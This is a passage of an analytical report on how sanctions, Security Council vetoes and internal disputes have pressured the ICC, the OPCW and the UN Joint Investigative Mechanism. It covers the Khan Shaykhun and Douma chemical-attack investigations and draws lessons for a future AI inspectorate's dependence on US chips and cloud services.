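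Immunity also restrains police and courts more than it restrains finance ministries and companies. A ministry can freeze an official's money without charging the official. A bank can close an account, and a software company can stop a service, without bringing a legal case. Some agreements offer slightly more protection. The agreement on the IAEA's privileges exempts its officials from immigration restrictions, so a state that had accepted it would probably breach it by barring an inspector from entry, but it places no duty on private banks.

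### The American listings

President Trump's Executive Order 14203 lets the US government sanction foreigners who help the International Criminal Court investigate Americans, or nationals of allies such as Israel, without the consent of those nationals' governments. Sanctions freeze a person's assets in American jurisdictions and bar them from the United States, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions*. Americans may not provide services to anyone under sanctions. DAWN (2026), an American rights group that is suing over the order, puts the maximum penalty for violations at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

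| Date | Officials the United States listed |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, prosecutor |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Solomy Balungi Bossa, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, Reine Alapini-Gansou and Beti Hohler |
| 20 August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou; deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin |
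| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president; Abdoulaye Seye, senior trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

The State Department counts 17 earlier listings, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Thirteen are the officials in the table, and the other four appear to be three Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories.

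Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, usually gave a general reason for the sanctions. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials* reports that he accused the officials sanctioned in August 2025 of helping to investigate or prosecute Americans or Israelis without either country's consent. He was more specific in December, when he wrote in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (Rubio, 2025) that Lordkipanidze and Damdin had voted with the majority against an Israeli appeal on 15 December, three days before he sanctioned them. The equivalent at an inspectorate would be sanctioning an inspector for signing a report.

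### Banks, bookings and email

American sanctions have effects in Europe because almost all international banks have close ties to the American financial system, as The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* explains. A bank in Paris or The Hague therefore has a reason to drop a sanctioned customer even if local law does not require it. Guillou, who is French, told Le Monde in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

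The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, usually allows a short period for ending existing business. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave people until 17 September 2026 to end their dealings with Akane and Seye, but any payment to either of them had to go into a blocked account. An American landlord could end a lease, for example, but could not return the deposit directly.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that banks in Britain had blocked his money. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements can both be true, because a supplier can keep serving an organisation while one person in it loses access. An inspectorate would have a serious problem if that person were its head.

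### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 Rubio announced a ban on transactions with the court, "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Quell (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Piece by piece’*, that the measures cut the court off from American financial services and technology companies and from the use of dollars.

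Most of this has yet to happen, because OFAC issued four licences the same day. Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) sets out their terms. One allows the court's routine business to continue until 7 April 2027, including salaries, insurance, utilities and members' contributions. Another covers telecommunications, cloud services and business software. The other two concern pensions and detainees. According to Xinhua, the State Department said the six-month licence would give the court's members time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The licence therefore also sets a deadline for negotiation.

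The earlier sanctions on individuals had not visibly changed the court's rulings. Its appeals judges ruled against Israel ten months after the first listing, when several of their colleagues were already under sanctions. The threat to the court itself may have more effect on its 125 member states, which began their annual meeting on 30 November. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reported that diplomats expected no agreement on reforms, but several said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of countries that have not joined, one of Washington's main complaints. An analyst quoted by DW said the United States had also pressed other countries to change their positions on the court, and in some cases their votes.

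### The argument about consent

The United States argues that the International Criminal Court has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it. Marc Weller, an international lawyer, traces this argument to an old principle that no state has to accept an international body's judgment without specifically consenting (*The US Sanctions Against the ICC*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). American officials add that their forces are unusually exposed because they serve all over the world.

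The court replies that it may try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute gives it jurisdiction if either the suspect's country or the country where the crime took place has joined. France can try an American for a murder committed there without Washington's permission, and on this view it may hand the same power to an international court. Weller broadly accepts this reasoning, though he describes the court's claim that it can act in the common interest of all states as "somewhat daring". He finds the point about exposed American forces less persuasive after the American operations in Iraq, Venezuela and Iran.

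The consent argument would not work against an inspectorate doing what its treaty allows. The United States belongs to the IAEA and the OPCW, has agreed to their inspections and has promised not to influence their staff. However, a government can always claim that an inspector went beyond what it agreed to, and American law does not require the president to prove such a claim before imposing sanctions. Executive Order 14203 rests on a declaration of national emergency, and a president could declare another one over an inspector accused of stealing a company's secrets, for example. Such sanctions would more clearly breach international law because the United States is a member, but banks would be just as likely to comply with them.

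### Russia's warrants

In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Russian investigators opened criminal cases against Khan and judges involved in the warrant, and the interior ministry put them on its wanted list. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight current or former judges to prison in their absence. Akane, who had helped approve the Putin warrant, was already on the wanted list when the United States sanctioned her. Russia was the only other country to have sanctioned her, according to Shelton (2026), in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*.

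The Russian measures keep officials out of Russia and any country that might hand them over. They do much less damage to daily life in The Hague than the American sanctions do, because few banks or software companies there depend on the Russian market. Only the United States can get European companies to help punish court officials. Both governments have targeted Khan and Akane, which makes it harder for either to argue that the court works for its rivals.

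Russia has also used its intelligence services. In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. They had travelled on diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them.

### The defences tried so far

The simplest defence was to move a meeting. The court's members had planned to meet in 2026 at the UN in New York, where officials under sanctions could not easily have attended. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) gives this and visa restrictions on some delegations and campaign groups as the reasons for meeting in The Hague instead. The move solved the immediate problem, but an inspectorate cannot relocate an inspection in the same way.

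Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court had paid its staff for the rest of that year because it feared that the United States would soon impose sanctions on the whole court. The United States did so more than a year later, after the prepaid months had passed, so the early payment turned out to be unnecessary. Paying salaries in advance protects employees against a sudden freeze for a few months, but it uses up cash and doesn't help the court pay its suppliers or receive contributions.

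In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Open-source code is harder to withdraw, because users may keep running and modifying their copies. But the change was slow, and in September 2026 Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, was still asking how the court would end its reliance on American technology. The new sanctions regime has not tested the replacement either, because American companies are licensed to keep supplying the court with software. The licence has no end date, according to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). A State Department spokesman told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests. The Treasury can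 revoke these exemptions when those interests change.

European governments have a stronger tool that they have not used. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies and citizens to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex. It also makes those sanctions void in European courts and lets people sue for damage the sanctions cause. The annex covers American measures on Cuba and Iran, and the European Commission could add the order on the court. Quell reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country hosts the court, called this the "nuclear option" but said the Netherlands had been talking to the Commission to ensure it could act quickly if necessary.

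In November, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas called the blocking statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December, EU justice commissioner Michael McGrath still would not say whether the Commission would use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He pointed instead to a recent notice meant to help European companies keep serving the International Criminal Court.

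The EU has welcomed Washington's readiness to talk (The Brussels Times, *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*, 2026), and activating the statute might end the talks. It would also leave European banks facing penalties in either the US or Europe. But if the EU waits, banks and insurers may leave well before April to be safe. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the licence expires.

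Even if the EU activates the statute, it may not help much. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) argues for using it but concedes that governments have applied it little and inconsistently. Al-Haq is a Palestinian human rights group that the United States sanctioned five months later. After the Commission brought American sanctions on Iran under the statute in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must consider how much a company would lose before they force it to keep a sanctioned customer. The statute also cannot compel a company in the United States to supply anyone.

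Some of those affected have gone to American courts. Three of the listed judges sued in June 2026, and MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that their case was still open when the United States listed the court. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates, on free speech grounds. Such rulings help Americans who want to work with the court, but they do not restore judges' access to bank accounts in Europe.

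None of these defences has restored normal life to the officials on the list. The court has kept operating since October mainly because the United States has licensed it to.

### Suppliers under one government's control

The court could plan to replace its office software because adequate alternatives exist, but specialised technology is harder to replace. In February 2025, *Artificial Sanctions*, by the legal scholar Thorne (2025), examined what the sanctions might mean for the court's use of AI and digital evidence. In September 2026, Thorne suggested to Anderson that Washington might see the court as an "institutional pilot", presumably for methods it could use against other bodies.

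An inspectorate for frontier AI would be more exposed than the court. It would need many advanced chips to test models, and would probably rent them through a cloud service. It would probably also use AI models in its own analysis. American companies design most of the leading chips and run the largest cloud services. US sanctions would require these companies to stop serving the inspectorate unless the Treasury gave them a licence. China could also restrict equipment and models from its companies, but an organisation based in Europe would usually depend less on Chinese products.

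The damage from sanctions would depend on what the inspectorate owned. A cloud provider can disconnect a customer within minutes, and so can a company that offers its model only over the internet. Chips in the inspectorate's own building and models it has already downloaded would keep working, although the inspectorate might lose access to repairs, spare parts and updates. It could finish an inspection already under way, but would fall behind the companies it inspects if the sanctions lasted.

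## The Russian vetoes and the fight over assigning blame in Syria

Sanctions put pressure on officials, but a veto can end their authority to do their job. In November 2017 Russia, an ally of Syria, vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the body that named those responsible for chemical attacks there. Seven months later, other states gave the task to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

### How the Joint Investigative Mechanism worked

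The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used in reported attacks in Syria, but the mission was not empowered to identify who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, a joint American and Russian initiative. The resolution created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible".

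Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the mechanism in 2017 with one deputy for investigations and another for political matters. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) explains how the mechanism worked. It could take up an attack only after the fact-finding mission had determined that the attack involved, or probably involved, chemical weapons. Investigators in The Hague then listed possible explanations, including any that member states had suggested, and looked for evidence beyond what the mission had collected. The mechanism could not compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions.

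The mechanism began with nine attacks (United Nations, 2016) and named a culprit in four. According to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, it blamed Syria's government for chlorine attacks at Talmenes in 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin in 2015, and Islamic State for a sulphur mustard attack at Marea in 2015. In October 2017 it attributed two more attacks, blaming Islamic State for using sulphur mustard at Umm Hawsh and the government for using sarin at Khan Shaykhun. It named no culprit in the other five of the eleven cases, which suggests that its leaders did not blame Syria by default.

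Uruguay's ambassador recalled that a late renewal of the one-year mandate in 2016 had stopped the mechanism's work for six months and that many experienced staff had left, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Delaying a renewal can therefore weaken an inspectorate even if the renewal eventually passes.

### The evidence on Khan Shaykhun

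The attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town outside government control, killed about 100 people on 4 April 2017 and poisoned another 200 who survived. Three days later the United States fired missiles at Shayrat, the Syrian airbase it believed the attack had come from. It had therefore committed itself to a view of who was responsible before any international body had reached a conclusion.

The mechanism examined eight scenarios and investigated two in depth: that an aircraft had dropped a bomb containing sarin, or that someone had set off a device on the ground. Forensic institutes confirmed that two witnesses' videos of explosions across the town were genuine and had been filmed between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning. Information from several sources, including Syria's government, placed Syrian aircraft close to the town at about that time. Experts judged that a heavy object travelling at high speed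 had most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread. A device on the ground would have needed the equivalent of about 10 kilograms of TNT and would have done more damage to the surroundings.

The chemical evidence was the strongest. The sarin at Khan Shaykhun was a binary type, made by mixing a precursor called DF with other ingredients. The OPCW had taken samples of Syria's DF in 2014, when the country was giving up its declared weapons. Laboratories compared these with samples from Khan Shaykhun and found the same distinctive impurities in both. Mulet told the Security Council that the combination would be very difficult to copy, even for someone who knew the exact composition, and that the production process pointed to a chemical plant.

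The Syrian government's account had also changed. In April it announced that its air force had bombed Khan Shaykhun with conventional weapons around midday. An air force representative later told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

The mechanism's leaders said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible, but acknowledged that they could not establish with certainty which type of aircraft had dropped the bomb or whether it had taken off from Shayrat. The match between the samples showed where the precursor came from but not who had released the sarin. No single piece of evidence was conclusive, but the government was the only party known to have had both the aircraft and the precursor.

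### The votes in the Security Council

The mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. The United States asked for a vote on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed waiting until 7 November so that the Council could discuss the report first. The Council rejected this by eight votes to four, with three abstentions, and Russia then vetoed the extension.

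| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | US text: one more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | US text: one more year, with some changes | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Russian text, put forward by Bolivia: one more year, with new instructions | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | Japanese text: one month, with a review of methods | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

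Nebenzia said that the Council should read the report before renewing the mandate. His British counterpart, Matthew Rycroft, answered that linking the renewal to the report was itself political. Rycroft had the better argument, because an inspectorate whose survival depends on its next report has a reason to write a cautious one. Egypt seems to have agreed, since it voted for the extension in October because the text had no connection with the report, but abstained on 16 November, saying that the Council should have kept the two separate. Still, governments commonly review a body's work before extending its mandate, and the Council could have waited two weeks without interrupting the mechanism's work.

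By 16 November the United States had added language on high standards of evidence and on reporting any lack of access to a site. Russia went much further in its text, asking for investigators to go to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat and praising Syria's "full and profound cooperation", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017).

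Japan's proposal the next day asked the Secretary-General to suggest changes to the mechanism's structure and methods. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that this request was almost identical to one in Russia's own draft. Russia vetoed the proposal anyway. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), Nebenzia said that the Secretary-General could not reconcile views so far apart, and that Russia would accept no extension until the Council had fixed the mechanism's fundamental flaws. He also accused the mechanism's leaders of a "fictitious investigation".

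Nebenzia argued that three Western permanent members had themselves shut down the mechanism by voting against Russia's text. But that text won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

### Russia's objections and the replies

The fullest exchange took place at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017), on 7 November. Vladimir Safronkov, speaking for Russia, compared the mechanism's work to a court case in which investigators had never visited the scene of the crime. He said UN security officials had already reached an agreement with the armed groups controlling the area. Mulet replied that those officials had still warned of artillery fire, air strikes and other risks. The crater had also lost much of its value as evidence, because people had disturbed it and then filled it with concrete. Russia's objection is stronger against the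 fact-finding mission, which investigated earlier and did not go to the town either.

Russia also complained that the mission had received its samples in another country and could not prove where they came from. This would be a serious weakness in most investigations, but Syria's government had supplied its own samples from Khan Shaykhun, and these contained the same impurities as the samples from non-governmental groups. The government had little apparent reason to hand over samples that falsely incriminated it. Safronkov suggested that someone else might have copied the Syrian recipe to frame the government, but he offered no evidence for this.

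The mechanism was more vulnerable to criticism over Shayrat. Its technical team visited the base in October but took no samples. Mulet explained that the base covered about 10 square kilometres and that there was little chance of finding a trace of a single chemical bomb. He was right that the investigators would have learned almost nothing from a negative result. But Safronkov said the team had the equipment and staff to take samples. Sampling would have taken little effort and removed an easy complaint.

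Safronkov raised two further points that the replies did not fully answer. Russian experts said the Syrian jet on the coalition's radar had flown alongside the town, not over it, and could not have hit it with an unguided bomb. The mechanism had not identified the aircraft, so it could not rule this out for that jet. He also noted that 57 of 247 patients appeared in hospital records before the attack. The mechanism had disclosed the irregularities in its evidence and concluded that they did not change its findings. Hospitals treating hundreds of people at once may keep poor records, but 57 patients is a large number to leave without a firm explanation.

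Safronkov compared Mulet unfavourably with Blix and ElBaradei, who he said had relied on verifiable facts. The comparison is a little unfair, since UN resolutions had given Blix and ElBaradei access throughout Iraq, while Mulet's team investigated during a war.

Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns. China and Egypt wanted visits to the sites, Ethiopia had doubts about the report's conclusions, and Kazakhstan found the case against the Syrian air force "not thoroughly convincing". Yet Ethiopia voted for all three extensions that Russia vetoed, and Kazakhstan voted for the two in November. Their votes show that a government could question the report and still support keeping the mechanism. Russia's refusal to extend it by even one month suggests that Russia objected to the finding against Syria at least as much as to the methods.

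### The special session of June 2018

The fact-finding mission survived the vetoes because it belonged to the OPCW. In early November 2017 it reported that someone had more than likely used sarin at Ltamenah, near Khan Shaykhun, on 30 March. After 17 November, no international inspectorate had the authority to identify who was responsible.

Attempts to find another way to assign blame gained urgency in March 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain and its allies then gathered enough support to call a special session of the OPCW's conference. On 27 June the members voted 82 to 24 to make the secretariat identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

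The 82 supporters made up about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members, so the measure passed only because the conference ignores abstentions. The same practice had helped the United States remove Bustani as the organization's head, and it now helped a different coalition get around a Russian veto.

Russia argued that the conference had no right to let the secretariat assign blame for chemical attacks. In its view, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the secretariat establish that an attack happened, but only the Security Council may assign responsibility. Giving the secretariat that power would therefore require a formal amendment. Under Article XV, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia or Syria could have blocked one.

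The sponsors replied that the conference was using powers it already had. The general power that Bustani's opponents had relied on also covers "the powers and functions" of the secretariat, and the conference must take the measures needed to ensure compliance. Under the convention's rules on investigating alleged use, inspectors must also report anything that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. The June decision borrows this language in directing the secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information that may bear on the weapons' origin.

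The sponsors have the stronger case, because it would be odd if members of a treaty banning the use of chemical weapons could never ask their own inspectors who had used them. But the rule about origin supports them less than it seems to, because knowing where a chemical came from doesn't establish who released it, as the Khan Shaykhun investigation showed. Russia also had a fair point about consent, since a state that joined when the secretariat had narrower tasks may see two-thirds of those voting widen them over its objection. No court has settled the question. The ILO Tribunal accepted in Bustani's case that the conference has broad powers, but it was deciding whether members could dismiss an employee.

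The inspectors could now name those responsible, but the council and the conference would still decide what followed.

### Money and a lost council seat

After losing the vote, opponents turned to the organisation's budget, which had to pay for the new work. In November 2018 Russia and China asked the conference to set up an expert group to examine the decision. The members rejected this by 82 votes to 30 and passed the 2019 budget by 99 to 27. A year later they approved the next budget, which also funded the investigators, by 106 to 19.

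Russia pays so little of the OPCW's budget that it had much less financial leverage than the United States had in Bustani's case. Blocking the budget would have taken more than a third of the votes cast, and Russia could not find that many allies.

In November 2023 Russia also failed to keep its seat on the OPCW's council, losing to Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine. This left it without a vote in the council. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and many governments were voting against it in international elections, so the result is poor evidence of what members thought about Syria.

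### The Investigation and Identification Team

The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Like the mechanism, it could examine only attacks where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. The 2018 decision also excluded cases on which the mechanism had already reported, so the team did not reinvestigate Khan Shaykhun.

| Report | Attack | Responsible, according to the team | Weapon |
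|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force | Sarin, chlorine, sarin |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State | Sulphur mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force | Chlorine |

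The team reports what it has "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Even so, it has been more specific than the mechanism was about Khan Shaykhun. According to extracts from its first report in Al-Bab (2020), an Su-22 of the air force's 50th Brigade flew from Shayrat on 30 March 2017 and dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 60 people. The attack on Khan Shaykhun came five days later, so this finding makes the mechanism's conclusion more plausible, though it does not prove who carried out the later attack.

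Later reports name smaller units or narrow windows of time. Al-Monitor (2021) reported that the helicopter over Saraqib was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government formation, and that 12 people had symptoms. At Kafr Zeita, a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder between 7:00 and 7:40 p.m., according to SNHR. Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reported that the chlorine injured at least 35 people near a field hospital. The team published that finding more than nine years after the attack. The delay had several causes, including Russia's vetoes, which left nobody to attribute new cases for about a year and a half.

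### Syria loses its vote

The OPCW's council acted on the Ltamenah report in July 2020, voting 29 to three, with nine abstentions, to set the 90-day deadline that Syria later missed. In the same decision, the council told Syria to correct its original declaration. The decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

In April 2021, the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. It had never punished a member this way before. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that Syria could no longer vote, stand for the council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by the convention.

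The penalty was mild for repeated attacks with banned weapons, but it mattered for the new team because it showed that most voting members would act on a report Russia considered unlawful. It also made the legal dispute more important, because if Russia was right, the members had punished Syria based on an investigation the secretariat had no power to carry out.

The suspension was to last until the OPCW's head reported that Syria had taken every step the council had demanded. This gave the head unusual influence, because under the decision friendly governments, however many, could not restore Syria's vote without that report.

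### The weapons found after Assad

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities accepted the OPCW's full mandate in Syria, including the identification team's work, and opened sites and records to inspectors. By late 2025 the organisation had visited 23 suspected sites, interviewed at least nine witnesses, and collected more than 6,000 documents and 30 samples, according to Ammon News.

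In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In June the new government added weapons, materials and sites to the old declaration. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

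Syria regained its rights before it had met the original condition. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the conference authorised the council to restore them after considering "any progress made". The council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Abdulghany notes that ten days earlier, 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open.

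The members had good reason to be flexible. The new government had not carried out the attacks, and its cooperation had produced more than years of demands on Assad had. Keeping the penalty until inspectors had resolved every question might have punished the new government for its predecessor's secrecy. But the members had replaced a factual test, applied by the OPCW's head, with their own political judgment. The conference said its decision set no precedent, though nothing prevents another suspended state from asking for the same treatment.

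### What the new evidence says about the old findings

The discoveries confirm that Assad's declaration was incomplete, as the secretariat had said for years. Syria and Russia had denied that the government used chemical weapons, and Syria claimed to have declared its whole programme. The discoveries remove an important part of that defence by showing that the government kept aerial bombs and rockets for chemical weapons. The materials the council has approved for destruction include some used to make a nerve agent. This fits the mechanism's finding that the sarin at Khan Shaykhun was made from Syrian precursor, and makes Russia's suggestion that someone copied the recipe less likely.

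However, a hidden stockpile does not show who ordered or carried out a particular attack. Flight records, orders or testimony from people involved could do that, and the documents inspectors have collected may include some. Such evidence could also resolve questions about Khan Shaykhun that the mechanism left open, such as which aircraft dropped the bomb.

Inspectors will need to treat this material with the same care as evidence from Assad's government. Syria's president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, founded the Nusra Front, the group that the mechanism said controlled Khan Shaykhun. Russia's theory that Assad's opponents staged the attack would implicate people close to the new government, so that government has an interest in what the files contain. The bombs are less open to this doubt because OPCW inspectors have examined them directly. But Syria is now destroying them, and Abdulghany warns that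 future criminal trials may lose the evidence unless inspectors first document the sites and preserve samples.

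## The dispute over the Douma findings

The dispute over Douma, a town near Damascus, came from inside the OPCW, whereas Russia had attacked the Khan Shaykhun report from outside the organisation that wrote it. Two former inspectors said that OPCW managers had left important evidence out of the published reports on Douma. Governments cannot easily judge such a complaint, because they depend on the secretariat to tell them what inspectors found. A state accused of an attack can also use the complaint to cast doubt on the secretariat's other reports.

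### The attack and the reports

On 7 April 2018, Syrian government forces were trying to retake Douma from rebels when dozens of people died in an apartment building there. Videos showed medics treating others for what looked like chlorine poisoning. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could not visit the site until about two weeks after the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. The three governments had therefore acted before inspectors collected any evidence there, and a finding that no chemical attack had occurred would have embarrassed them.

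The OPCW's account of the attack went through several versions:

| Version | Date | Position on what happened |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, never published | June 2018 | Left open both a chemical attack and "a non chemical-related incident" |
| Shorter replacement, never published | June 2018 | Claimed evidence of a chemical attack, by the dissenters' account |
| Interim report | July 2018 | Traces of chlorinated chemicals, but no conclusion about what they meant |
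| Final report | March 2019 | "Reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas |
| Attribution report | January 2023 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine |

Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, wrote most of the first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. Managers published parts of it as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), an article strongly critical of the dissenters. Maté's *'Highly Protected'* (2026), which takes Whelan's side, says that senior officials first tried to rush out a replacement that overstated the evidence, and that Whelan stopped it with an email of protest. The OPCW says Whelan then confirmed in writing that he and the other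 drafters agreed on the version it released. If both accounts are right, Whelan's internal objection worked in the summer of 2018, and the more serious complaint is about the final report.

The OPCW (2023) later published the findings of its identification team, which member states had created in June 2018 to name those responsible. The team concluded that at least one helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had flown from Dumayr airbase and dropped two yellow cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 p.m. One ruptured on the roof of an apartment building, and the gas killed 43 people, whom the team named. The other crashed into an empty apartment and leaked slowly. The team had statements from 66 witnesses, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files, but Syria never let it visit the sites.

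Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack with Western support. The team divided this claim into scenarios it could examine: people acting for the camera, bodies brought from elsewhere, cylinders placed by hand next to existing holes, and bleach or pesticide spread to imitate chlorine. It asked both governments for evidence. Syria did not reply, and Russia answered only that the team had no legal authority to investigate. The team reported finding no concrete information to support the scenarios.

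### The cylinders

Ian Henderson, an inspector who had helped the mission in Syria, wrote an engineering assessment of the two cylinders. It was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report came out. A group of British academics sceptical of the official account published the assessment online in May. One cylinder lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof, and the other lay on a balcony over a hole into the room below. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, suspicion would fall on the rebels who held the town.

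The OPCW answered that Henderson had played only a minor part and had not seen all the evidence. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) said that he was never a member of the mission, although he had taken measurements at one location and helped to process the cylinders. In late 2018 the mission had consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, whose work he had not seen.

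According to Al-Bab, the OPCW also told Henderson to give his assessment to the identification team, because it concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's task. This was a weak reason to leave the assessment out of the mission's report. Whether the cylinders fell or someone placed them also bears on whether there was an attack at all, and the mission had hired its own experts to study the cylinders.

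The identification team has since answered Henderson's technical argument. It consulted two specialists in trajectories and terminal velocity who had never worked on the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and had two outside institutions run separate drop trials. It also considered whether someone could have placed the cylinders by hand, thrown them from a neighbouring building or launched them from the ground. Daily Sabah reported that the team traced the modification and filling of the cylinders to Dumayr, the helicopter's base.

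Nobody can now repeat the measurements on the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in 2018 that it was keeping them in a secure place for its own investigation, but it never shared the results. In July 2021 it reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed the cylinders.

### The cause of death

The toxicology is the dissenters' strongest technical argument. In June 2018 Whelan and two colleagues went to Germany to consult military toxicologists, who, Maté writes, ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, without escaping, and foam had quickly covered their mouths and noses. A nerve agent would fit the foaming better, but the OPCW's laboratories found none. Maté adds that the then head of the OPCW laboratory reported that the toxicologists had also suggested someone might have staged the attack.

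Maté is an advocate for the dissenters, but he quotes the OPCW's own acknowledgement, in a later case before the ILO Tribunal, that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". Whelan had helped to gather the toxicologists' opinion before leaving, so the OPCW's usual reply to him, that he left in August 2018 and missed most of the analysis, does not explain the omission.

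The identification team consulted a different toxicologist, who found the symptoms "overall, consistent with exposure to chlorine gas in very high concentrations". The team's account also suggests why people did not escape. Some were sheltering from air strikes in the basement, where the gas spread. UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* describes others who went upstairs, towards the leaking cylinder, because they knew that the gas was heavier than air. Maté objects that the new toxicologist assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in the videos. The chemical and ballistic evidence outweighs this gap, but the OPCW does not seem to have published a direct reply to the German opinion.

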